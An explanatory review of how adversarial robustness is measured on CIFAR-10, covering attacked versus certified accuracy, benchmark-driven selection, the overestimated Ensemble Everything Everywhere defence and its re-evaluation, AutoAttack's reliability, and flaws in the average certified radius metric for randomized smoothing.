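# Benchmark-driven selection in CIFAR-10 adversarial robustness research: when a better score is not better robustness

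## How robustness is scored on CIFAR-10, and where a score can part from the property it stands for

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list. Many classifiers that do very well on ordinary pictures mislabel pictures that someone has deliberately altered slightly. Such a picture is called an adversarial example, and the change can be too small to see on a screen. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts that two groups found the problem independently. Battista Biggio's group showed that an attacker could get past support vector machines and neural networks by altering their inputs, and Christian Szegedy's group saw the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Random noise of the same size rarely causes these errors, so an attacker has to search for a change that does, though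 the search takes fairly little computation.

Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving the right answer under such changes. Researchers have written thousands of papers on it, and a large share of them report results on CIFAR-10, a dataset built by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. According to Krizhevsky's page for the dataset, it has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, 6,000 for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. 50,000 pictures are for training and 10,000 are for testing, with 1,000 test pictures per class. Every pixel has one-byte red, green and blue values, so a picture is a list of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255.

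### Norm balls and radii

Measuring robustness requires a threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make to an image. On CIFAR-10 the threat model is nearly always a norm ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance ε (the radius) of the original. The two most common distances are ℓ∞, the largest difference between two images in any one of their 3,072 values, and ℓ2, the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For an image with only two values, the ℓ∞ ball would be a square and the ℓ2 ball a circle (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*).

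Papers rescale the byte values to run from 0 to 1, so they give radii as fractions of 255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in either direction, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, choosing the most harmful direction for each. The other common ℓ∞ radius, 2/255, appears mostly in work on robustness proofs.

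For ℓ2 the conventional radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or roughly 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Each radius limits the combined size of the changes across the whole image. At 36/255 the attacker can change a single value by 36 steps, or every value by about two thirds of a step. (Fractions of a step count because the mathematics treats values as continuous.) A change of 8 steps to every value, which the larger ℓ∞ ball permits, has an ℓ2 length of about 443/255, more than four times the largest of the three ℓ2 radii. Scores under the two norms are therefore not comparable.

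*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the ℓ2 radius of 36/255 to give a ball of roughly the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. It multiplied the ℓ∞ radius by √(d/π), where d is the number of input values. With d = 1,024 this gives 36/255, but 1,024 is the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The number of input values is 3,072, for which the same rule gives about 62.5/255. The 36/255 radius remained in use anyway, along with its double and triple, 72/255 and 108/255, although nobody derived any of the three from what a real attacker can do.

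A classifier has a different score at each radius. The largest CIFAR-10 model in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) is provably robust on 81.7% of the test images at a radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

### Four kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which it gives the correct label on every image in the norm ball. Researchers who accept the norm ball want to know robust accuracy, but they can rarely compute it. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values has up to 17 possible settings, so nobody can try all the combinations. There is no general shortcut either. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore bound robust accuracy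 from above and below.

Researchers bound robust accuracy from above by running an attack, which searches the ball around each test image for an image that the classifier mislabels, usually by following the gradient of the classifier's error. Attacked accuracy is the share of test images still classified correctly after the search. Researchers bound robust accuracy from below with proofs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no allowed change alters the label. The label must also be correct because the proof shows only that it is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong can have a certificate that it will stay wrong.

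The order of the numbers follows from the definitions. If an image counts as certified, the classifier is right on every image in its ball, so the image also counts as robust. If an image is robust, there is no adversarial example for any attack to find, so it survives whatever attack the tester runs. The certified images are thus a subset of the robust ones, and the robust ones a subset of the survivors:

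certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

(The last step holds because the attacker may also leave the image alone.) Take a made-up test set of ten images.

| Images | Correct when unaltered | Survives the attack | Correct on the whole ball | Proof found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5–6 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | no |
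| 8–9 | yes | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | no | no | no |

Clean accuracy is 90%, attacked accuracy 70%, robust accuracy 60% and certified accuracy 40%. Attacked accuracy is higher than robust accuracy because the attack missed an adversarial example for image 7. Certified accuracy is lower than robust accuracy because the prover could not show that images 5 and 6 are safe, although they are. A tester sees only the clean, attacked and certified accuracies, and knows that robust accuracy lies between 40% and 70%.

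The inequality above assumes that the program computing the lower bound has no bugs. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and co-workers found exploitable errors in the reference code of one well-known certifier. In one demonstration, it certified a model on 98.42% of the test images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at a radius within which attacks found adversarial examples. This was due to a bug in the code rather than a flaw in the mathematics.

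There are three main ways to get a certificate. In certified training, researchers train a network so that a separate program, called a verifier, can prove its answers stable, often by tracking the range of values each layer can produce. Lipschitz networks have a built-in limit on how fast their output can change with the input, so a large enough lead of the top label over the runner-up proves the answer stable. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image, and the size of the majority gives a radius that is valid only with high probability.

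### Why one small dataset

The computation required is part of the explanation. The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the images during training and teaches the network to label the attacked versions correctly. With the customary ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Proving robustness takes even more, and in the survey by Li and colleagues, the methods that decide every case exactly scaled only to networks of CIFAR-10 size. Small images made it possible for a university group to try an idea at all. This advantage has shrunk at the top of the rankings, where Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images and more than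 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best model.

Once enough papers had used the same images and radii, researchers also needed a CIFAR-10 score to compare a new method with earlier ones. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, formalized this comparison by ranking models mainly on their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, at fixed radii.

CIFAR-10 is still a hard test of robustness, which is unusual for a dataset of its age. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 robust models on the leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. Their average accuracy under attack is 53.44% and the best reaches 75.28%, so the benchmark still separates good methods from bad ones. Undefended classifiers had passed 99% clean accuracy on the same images by 2019 and now reach 99.5%, which leaves almost no room for improvement in plain classification.

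### Goodhart's law, and selection without gaming

Researchers have put a great deal of effort into raising a few scores on 10,000 small images, and many times they have done so by making classifiers more robust. The standard worry is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The gains in robustness show that the law is too strong if taken literally, so we need to know when targeting a score makes it a worse measure of robustness, and how much worse.

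El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal. They prove that which law applies depends on the discrepancy between measure and goal, and in particular on how often that discrepancy is very large. As a mild case, suppose a method's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A method that scores two points above the average is then expected to be only one point above average in true quality. Half of its lead is luck, on average, but the top scorer still has the highest expected quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which takes up a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, calls this effect "regressional". It also describes an "extremal" effect, where optimisation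 goes beyond the range in which measure and goal were related. The extremal effect is harder to predict, because the relation appeared to hold in every case that anyone had checked.

None of this requires anyone to cheat. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models competing laboratories that are all honest but use different methods. Laboratories whose methods yield more publications have more successors, and the successors inherit those methods. That is enough for natural selection, and research in the model gets worse without anyone intending it. The paper also presents evidence from the behavioural sciences, where methodologists have warned since 1962 that studies are too small. Across 44 reviews covering about half a century of papers, the average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, with no sign of improvement.

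The same conditions hold on CIFAR-10. Training recipes vary, and scores affect how papers are judged. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) says that a state-of-the-art result is a key factor in peer review across machine learning. Recipes are also passed on, because people start from published work that did well. Bartoldson and colleagues report that they took over the training procedure of a leading entry on RobustBench, including the attack's step size and the weights in the loss. They built on it and raised accuracy under attack from 71% to 74%. Selection by score can therefore help, but it favours anything that raises the score, and improving robustness is only one way to raise it.

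Selection fills behavioural science journals with false findings, but a sound certificate is true whatever its author hoped for. If selection misleads in certified robustness, it must do so by favouring methods that do well on what the score covers and badly on what it leaves out. The best idea also doesn't always get the best score. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) presents evidence that the choice of tasks strongly affects which methods come out ahead, and argues that a method also has to arrive at the right time and fit the tricks then in use.

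### Where the score and the goal part

The goal is a classifier that resists real attackers. The published score can misrepresent that resistance because of any of four things, namely the statistic that summarizes the results, the strength of the attack or proof, the fixed sample of test images, and the norm ball.

Each of the 10,000 test images has its own largest safe radius, and a paper summarizes these radii in one or a few numbers. Suppose one classifier has proofs for six images out of ten at a radius of 36/255 and for none at 108/255, while another has proofs for five out of ten at both. The first scores higher at 36/255, but most people would want the second. The average certified radius, common in randomized smoothing, has the opposite weakness, because very large radii for a few easy images can raise it.

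A weak attack makes attacked accuracy too high. Croce and colleagues warn that a badly chosen attack, or a good one with bad settings, can make a model look more robust than it is. Some defences work mainly by spoiling the gradient that the attacker follows, which makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them. A loose proof method makes certified accuracy too low, so developers can raise it by making networks easier to prove things about. In the ten-image example, retraining might raise certified accuracy from 40% to 50% while robust accuracy fell from 60% to 50%, leaving a less robust network with a better guarantee. Someone who needs guarantees may still be right to prefer the retrained network, which is one reason why certified scores are harder to dismiss than attacked ones.

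Every group tests on the same sample of 10,000 images. Bartoldson and colleagues mention two successive records for attacked accuracy, 70.69% and 71.07%, a difference of 38 images. A gap like that may be real, but when many groups try many variants and publish the best, some will win because of the particular images in the test set. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* cites a review of MS MARCO, a leaderboard in another field, that found no statistically significant difference between the top three models.

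Finally, the norm ball is a stand-in however robustness is defined. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "necessary but not sufficient", since an attacker outside the laboratory may rotate an image or shift its colours without staying within an ℓ∞ limit. The ball can also include images that no longer fit their original label. In a small study with human participants, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this was true of about 10% of the attacked images that AutoAttack produced against their best model. A classifier that gives such an image a different label has arguably done nothing wrong, but its score still falls.

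Unfair comparison between methods is a separate problem, because it can arise even when every score is accurate. Most methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy against certified accuracy. Suppose one paper reports 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy, and a later one reports 76% and 63%. The later method may be better, or its developers may just have chosen a setting that favours certified accuracy, or tuned more thoroughly. One pair of scores per method isn't enough to tell which. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that such comparisons were the norm in certified training. Researchers mostly tuned by hand until they had one configuration that compared well with the previous record, and most papers did not disclose the tuning objective.

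## A defence that passed the standard attack: Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A classifier's accuracy under attack depends on the attack as much as on the classifier, and the people who built a defence usually choose the attack used to test it. In the early years of the field, they mostly ran standard attacks that were not tailored to their defence. Many defences scored well against these but later failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence.

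In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to hold against an attacker with full knowledge of the network; the two accepted defences that came with proofs were left out. Seven of the nine worked mainly by making the attacker's search fail. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. For the four of the seven with CIFAR-10 results, accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9%.

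Developers responded by running adaptive attacks themselves. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they attacked thirteen recent defences from the top conferences, they broke all thirteen with existing techniques, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline model. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. Twelve of the thirteen groups acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply.

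### Gradient masking

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from an image inside the norm ball and computes the gradient of the network's error, which is how the error would change with a tiny change in each pixel value. It moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the error, pulls the image back if it has left the ball, and repeats this tens or hundreds of times. The attack works only if the gradient leads towards adversarial examples. A defence masks its gradients when they don't lead there, even though adversarial examples still lie nearby.

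Athalye and colleagues found three ways this happens. A defence may contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding the pixel values. It may add randomness, so that each gradient the attacker computes comes from a slightly different classifier. Or it may run such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to almost zero or becomes extremely large. Each problem has a remedy. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation.

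Masking also leaves signs. An attack that ignores gradients shouldn't beat one that uses them, and an attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should always succeed. If either expectation fails, the gradient-based attack is probably getting stuck. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs and cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to use it as a pass-or-fail test anyway. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argued that a defence can show none of the five signs and still get its score from masking.

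### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that leaves the developer no attacks to choose and no settings to adjust. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically and differ in how they measure the network's error. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes and checks how the output responds. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to flip, so an image counts as correct only if all four fail. Croce and Hein combined the attacks because some classifiers completely defeat one or two of them, but in Croce and Hein's tests at least one always worked well.

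A month earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". RobustBench deals with this by restricting which models it accepts. Croce and colleagues require that a model have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. They argue that defences that break these rules and have no proof of robustness often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and say they will lift them if somebody finds a reliable standard test for the excluded kinds of model.

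AutoAttack can be too weak even for entries that follow the rules. One entry was a network that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers did this to spoil the gradient, and had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, with more than ten points of the drop due to Square Attack. Running Square Attack thirty times from different random starts lowered it to 7.4%. Croce and colleagues then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers the score more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks achieved.

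The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for a model, and Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. They say this is meant to prevent "overadaptation" of new defences to AutoAttack. A group that tries fifty designs and keeps the best scorer may only have found one that AutoAttack is bad at attacking.

### The defence and its score

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, described a defence that needs no adversarial training. It has three components.

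The first is the input, which combines four versions of each picture, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with random noise, a small random shift, and slight changes of contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan modelled this on the constant small movements of the human eye. The second is a set of extra readouts from the network's intermediate layers. They had noticed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, readouts from most of the earlier layers still classify it as a dog.

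The third component, CrossMax, combines the layers' scores so that no single layer can dominate. Suppose three layers score a picture of a dog. Two of them score "dog" above "car", by 5 to 3 and by 4 to 1, but the attacker has pushed the third layer's scores to 2 for "dog" and 12 for "car". With a plain average, "car" wins by 5.3 to 3.7. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's top score from all of that layer's scores, which leaves 0 and −2, 0 and −3, and −10 and 0. It then subtracts each class's top score across the layers from all of that class's scores, which changes nothing here because both top scores are already 0. Finally, it uses a lower-ranked score for each class instead of the highest. The second-highest is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car", so "dog" wins. The released code uses the third-highest.

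Fort and Lakshminarayanan cite Goodhart's law and describe their aim as an "anti-Goodhart ensemble", one that keeps working under attack.

Their best model without adversarial training combined three of these networks. It scored 71.88% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which would have put it third on RobustBench, where the leader had 73.71%. With a little adversarial training the score was 78.13%, a record by more than four points. The models were tested on just 128 images and got 92 and 100 right, so chance alone could move either score by seven or eight points.

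A larger problem with the comparison was that the defence adds fresh noise every time it classifies an image, so RobustBench's rules exclude it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used a variant of AutoAttack for randomised models, which consists of two PGD-type attacks with averaged gradients. It leaves out Square Attack, and with it the comparison that triggers the 0.2-point warning. Randomness also makes the score ambiguous. A smaller network still classified 44.53% of the images correctly after the second attack, but it got 64.06% right when the attacked images were run through it again, presumably because the new noise corrected some of the errors. Fort and Lakshminarayanan report the higher number as the attacked accuracy.

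Ensemble Everything Everywhere was careful by the standards of the field. It ran AutoAttack's variant for randomised models only at the very end and did not tune against it. It also checked for gradient masking and judged it very unlikely. During development, however, it measured progress with two of AutoAttack's attacks. It found, for instance, that networks reached good clean accuracy at both high and low learning rates (the size of the steps taken in training), but high attacked accuracy only at low ones, and it kept the rate that scored best. The final test used close relatives of the same two attacks, so it was unlikely to reveal a weakness that both shared.

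### The re-evaluation

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, trained the defence with its developers' released code. The team included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had helped break earlier defences. Their CIFAR-10 model scored 88.9% on clean images and 61.8% under AutoAttack, the latter averaged over ten runs on 100 test images. These results were consistent with the figures in the developers' code repository. The larger models behind the 72% and 78% scores were not public, so outside researchers could not attack them.

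Before building an attack, Zhang and colleagues ran two existing diagnostics, either of which would have given warning. They first plotted the network's error over a two-dimensional slice of image space around a test image. The surface was covered in spikes, and an attack that climbs it by following the local slope would stop at almost any of them. Freezing the noise made the surface much smoother, though one large trap remained. Averaging over the noise smoothed the surface on a large scale but left small spikes.

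The other diagnostic is a unit test for attacks. The tester replaces the last layer of the network and retrains it so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack from the original evaluation. That attack found the adversarial examples only 60% of the time. Because it missed 40% of the examples known to exist, its failure to find any for 62% of the test images is poor evidence that those images have none.

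In their adaptive attack, Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average and attacked that easier model, averaging over the noise. They then transferred the results to the real defence, continued the search there for a few steps, and tried again where it failed. CrossMax was the main obstacle because it takes each class's score from whichever layer gives the third-highest one, and that layer changes as the attacker alters the image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described this effect as a strength. It does confuse an attacker who follows the gradient of the full defence, but it doesn't remove the adversarial examples, and attacking the averaged model helps to find them.

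In the corrected evaluation, CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack fell from 61.8% to about 11%. With 100 images, each figure is uncertain by several percentage points, which is small compared with the drop of about 50 points.

The first version of the evaluation wrongly reported 3.5% because of an error in the attack code. The attack ran in up to twenty rounds, and each round was supposed to stay within 8/255 of the original image. The code measured the distance from the previous round's output instead, so the changes added up. Fort (2025) reports in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the largest change to any pixel value was 8/255 after the first round, about 16/255 after the second and about 24/255 after the third, and that twenty rounds could take it to 160/255. One image Fort shows is visibly damaged, with a change of 83/255,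 about ten times the limit. Fort found the error in December 2024 while trying to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the size of the change. Jie Zhang confirmed it by email, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had thus published a robustness figure that was too high, and the evaluators one that was too low. The evaluators' mistake was easier to catch, since anyone with the attacked images can measure how far they are from the originals. Fort and Lakshminarayanan could have discovered that their attack was missing adversarial examples only by writing a better attack or running something like the unit test.

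Fort maintains that the defence keeps some real robustness. Fort measured a preliminary attacked accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using a larger network than the one Zhang and colleagues attacked and enforcing the limit. The original paper had reported 46% on that dataset for a single network of the same kind. Fort adds that some of the successful attacks also fool people, which is an objection to the norm ball rather than to the attack. The two sides still disagree about how much robustness is left, though Fort concedes that the defence has some weakness to attacks within the limit.

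### Why meaningful gradients were not evidence

Much of the enthusiasm for the defence came from pictures made with it. Changing a plain grey square step by step until an ordinary classifier labels it "apple" usually produces an image that looks like noise. With this model, the same process produces something like an apple. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model whose attacks usually look meaningful to people will also be robust.

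Zhang and colleagues explain why this was persuasive. The search produced an apple, so the gradients were evidently meaningful, which seemed to rule out masking. Networks that really are robust, such as adversarially trained ones, also tend to produce meaningful pictures. But a model can have meaningful gradients without being robust, as this one did.

The apple pictures also come from much larger changes than the robustness claim covers. The searches that produce them may change a pixel value by half its range or more, whereas the claim concerns changes of 3%. A surface can slope the right way over long distances and still be too jagged close up for a small-step search, and the averaged plot showed roughly that. In the original paper, Fort and Lakshminarayanan also got recognisable images from seven ordinary classifiers with no defence, by building the change from several resolutions at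 once and adding noise and jitter to the search. This suggests that the images are better evidence of how the search works than of whether the model resists attack.

### Where AutoAttack has held up

The leaderboard is still useful despite this case. Nearly all of its top entries use adversarial training, and stronger attacks on those models have found very little that AutoAttack missed.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) presents a program that builds a set of attacks, adding at each step the attack that gains the most successes per unit of computation. Liu, Peng and Tang used it to build a set against one adversarially trained model, ranked 49th on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks, then ran that set unchanged on the leading entries as of January 2022. For each of the top ten, the set found a lower accuracy than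 AutoAttack had, by 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points, or one to nine images out of 10,000. The top score fell from 66.58% to 66.53%.

This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the program used much the same attacks as AutoAttack and did not adapt them to each model. Similar attacks may all miss the same weakness, as the case above shows. The longer record of attacks on a single model is more convincing. Athalye and colleagues tested the best-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in 2018 and could not invalidate its developers' claims. It then became the usual model for trying out new attacks. In the comparison by Croce and colleagues, the best attack on it led the second-best by only 0.03 points, and the second-best led the third by 0.04. If the network had a large weakness within the norm ball, somebody would probably have found it.

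The accuracy of AutoAttack's robustness estimates therefore depends on the kind of model. The estimates were within a tenth of a percentage point for the leading adversarially trained networks, but about fifty points too high for Ensemble Everything Everywhere. A large overestimate is more likely for a new defence that avoids adversarial training, so developers of such defences have the least reason to rely on the standard score.

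### Diffusion purification, and defences from 2026

Purification defences have had similar trouble. They put a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step, in front of an ordinary classifier. They add noise to the incoming picture, which should drown out the attacker's change, and then use the diffusion model to remove the noise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced a well-known version, DiffPure, and reported that standard attacks had little effect on it. The paper also cited DiffPure's high accuracy under Square Attack as direct evidence that its robustness did not come from gradient masking.

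AutoAttack was a poor test of such a system. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), it fails because the gradient vanishes or explodes over the many denoising steps, takes a lot of memory to compute, and is erratic because of the noise. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) adds that most developers had used an approximate gradient to save memory and treated the resulting attack as the strongest available.

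Kassis and co-workers published DiffBreak, an attack designed for purification defences, in 2025. *TARO* (2026) ran the low-frequency version of DiffBreak on 64 CIFAR-10 images, and the robust accuracy of a recent form of DiffPure fell to 0.0%. This attack uses a measure of visual similarity instead of an ℓ∞ bound. The 0.0% therefore reflects both a better search and a different threat model, so it is not directly comparable with DiffPure's published 71.29% at 8/255.

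*TARO* presents a purification defence and tests it against DiffBreak, which is the right kind of test. Other developers in 2026 still rely on AutoAttack. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a classifier from coupled oscillators that start in random states. They report 76.63% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's variant for randomised models. They also ran longer PGD attacks, Square Attack, and a transfer test with adversarial examples made for a different network, but none of these attacks was designed around the oscillators.

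One of the extra tests gives some cause for concern. The transferred examples, made without access to the defence, cut accuracy to 70.59%, six points lower than an attack with full access did. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well, and the reverse is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. Habibi and colleagues report this openly and say that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further. They also found that letting each oscillator turn in four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy from 87% to 92% but cut accuracy under attack from 77% to almost zero. Robustness may depend on that one setting, or the setting may only hide the gradient, which would produce the same pattern. An adaptive attack is needed to find out which explanation is right.

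### Testing the attacks

Another approach is to evaluate the attacks themselves. *AttackBench* (2024) notes that new attacks, like new defences, are published with experiments showing that they beat their predecessors, but the conditions differ from paper to paper. It compared more than 100 implementations under equal conditions and found that very few performed notably better than the rest.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that gives every attack the same budget of queries to the network. For each radius, the benchmark records the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved. It then scores each attack's "optimality" from 0 to 1 by how closely the attack follows the curve of these minimums. The most troubling result is that APGD, the step-adjusting form of PGD inside AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in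 another. The two implementations differ in details such as the number of restarts and the error measure. A developer who picked the second library in good faith could report considerably higher robustness for the same model than one who picked the first.

AttackBench can find a bad implementation, but it scores each attack against the best of the attacks it has tried. If they all fail on some network, they all score well on it. Like attacked accuracy, an AttackBench score cannot show that a network has no adversarial examples left to find.

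Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one attack to succeed, whereas a defender has to show that none can. A certificate proves this for a given image and radius. Certified accuracy therefore doesn't depend on how hard the developers tried to break their own model, so a spiky error surface can't inflate it and it won't fall when someone finds a better attack. Randomized smoothing, which provides such certificates, uses noise and voting as Ensemble Everything Everywhere did, but it needs a thousand or so noisy copies of each image, whereas the 2024 defence made a single pass.

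## Average certified radius in randomized smoothing

From 2020 on, most papers that proposed a new training method for randomized smoothing reported the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean of the proven radii of the test images. The certificates were valid, but ACR could rise while accuracy on hard images fell.

### From noisy copies to a radius

Smoothing takes a majority vote over the labels that a base classifier, which can be any ordinary classifier, gives to the noisy copies. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation σ that is usually 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for pixel values between 0 and 1. Even 0.25 is a lot of noise, equal to about 64 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, so the base classifier needs training on noisy images. The simplest method, Gaussian training, adds the same kind of noise to the training set.

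Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99.

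The proof bounds how much an attacker can change the votes by shifting the image, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all base classifiers with the same p_A at the original image, the one most vulnerable to a given shift divides image space along a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the image. When the centre of the cloud reaches that boundary, half the copies lie on the wrong side and the vote is tied. No other base classifier with that p_A ties at a shorter distance. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from p_A alone.

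For a neural network, p_A has no exact formula, so the tester estimates it. The standard procedure guesses the most common label from 100 noisy copies, then counts how often that label occurs in another N copies, where N is normally 100,000. The tester uses the count to calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A, which is wrong with probability at most α, conventionally 0.001. The tester then uses this bound in place of p_A in the radius formula. If the bound is 0.5 or less, the image gets no certificate. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 99,000 of the 100,000 copies "dog". The lower bound is then about 0.989, and the radius is about 1.1.

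Even if all N copies agree, the lower bound is only α^(1/N), which is 0.99993 for N = 100,000. No radius can then exceed about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is. More copies would raise this limit only very slowly, and they take a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image, or about 42 hours for the whole test set. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Practitioners therefore have a strong reason to choose a smaller N, which shrinks every radius.

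### One number for all radii

A classifier smoothed with little noise has high certified accuracy at small radii and none at large ones. Using a lot of noise lets it certify large radii, but it classifies fewer images correctly.

*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the average certified radius (ACR) because it is hard to compare two models "unless one is uniformly better than the other" at all radii. ACR is the sum of the test images' certified radii, counting misclassified images as zero, divided by the number of images. Three images with radii of 1.2, 0.3 and zero have an ACR of 0.5. ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so every radius contributes to it.

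MACER trains a network by maximizing its certified radius directly. In the MACER paper's results at σ = 0.25, it had 81% certified accuracy at radius 0, against 74% for SmoothAdv, an earlier method that trains on adversarial examples. At radius 0.75, SmoothAdv was ahead, 47% to 43%. Certified accuracy therefore gave no overall ranking, but average certified radius (ACR) put MACER ahead, 0.556 to 0.538.

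The same paper notes that Φ⁻¹ is extremely steep when p_A is close to 1, a property that later caused problems. The steepness made training unstable, so Zhai and colleagues capped the radius in their training objective, but not in the metric.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) reported early evidence, in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, that mean certified radius can rise while accuracy becomes less even across classes. At σ = 0.12, their smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier got 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles right. At σ = 1.00, it got 22% of cats and 68% of ships right, while the mean certified radius had risen from 0.28 to 0.50. They attribute the imbalance to smoothing itself, which shrinks a class's region of image space when other classes surround it. They were studying smoothing rather than ACR, but a developer who tracked only the mean radius would have seen an improvement.

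### A constant classifier with a good score

In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) call on researchers to stop using the metric.

Their first argument concerns a classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same label. Noise can't change its answer, so p_A is 1 everywhere, and on images with that label its certified radius is as large as N allows. This maximum radius grows without bound as N increases, so the constant classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR.

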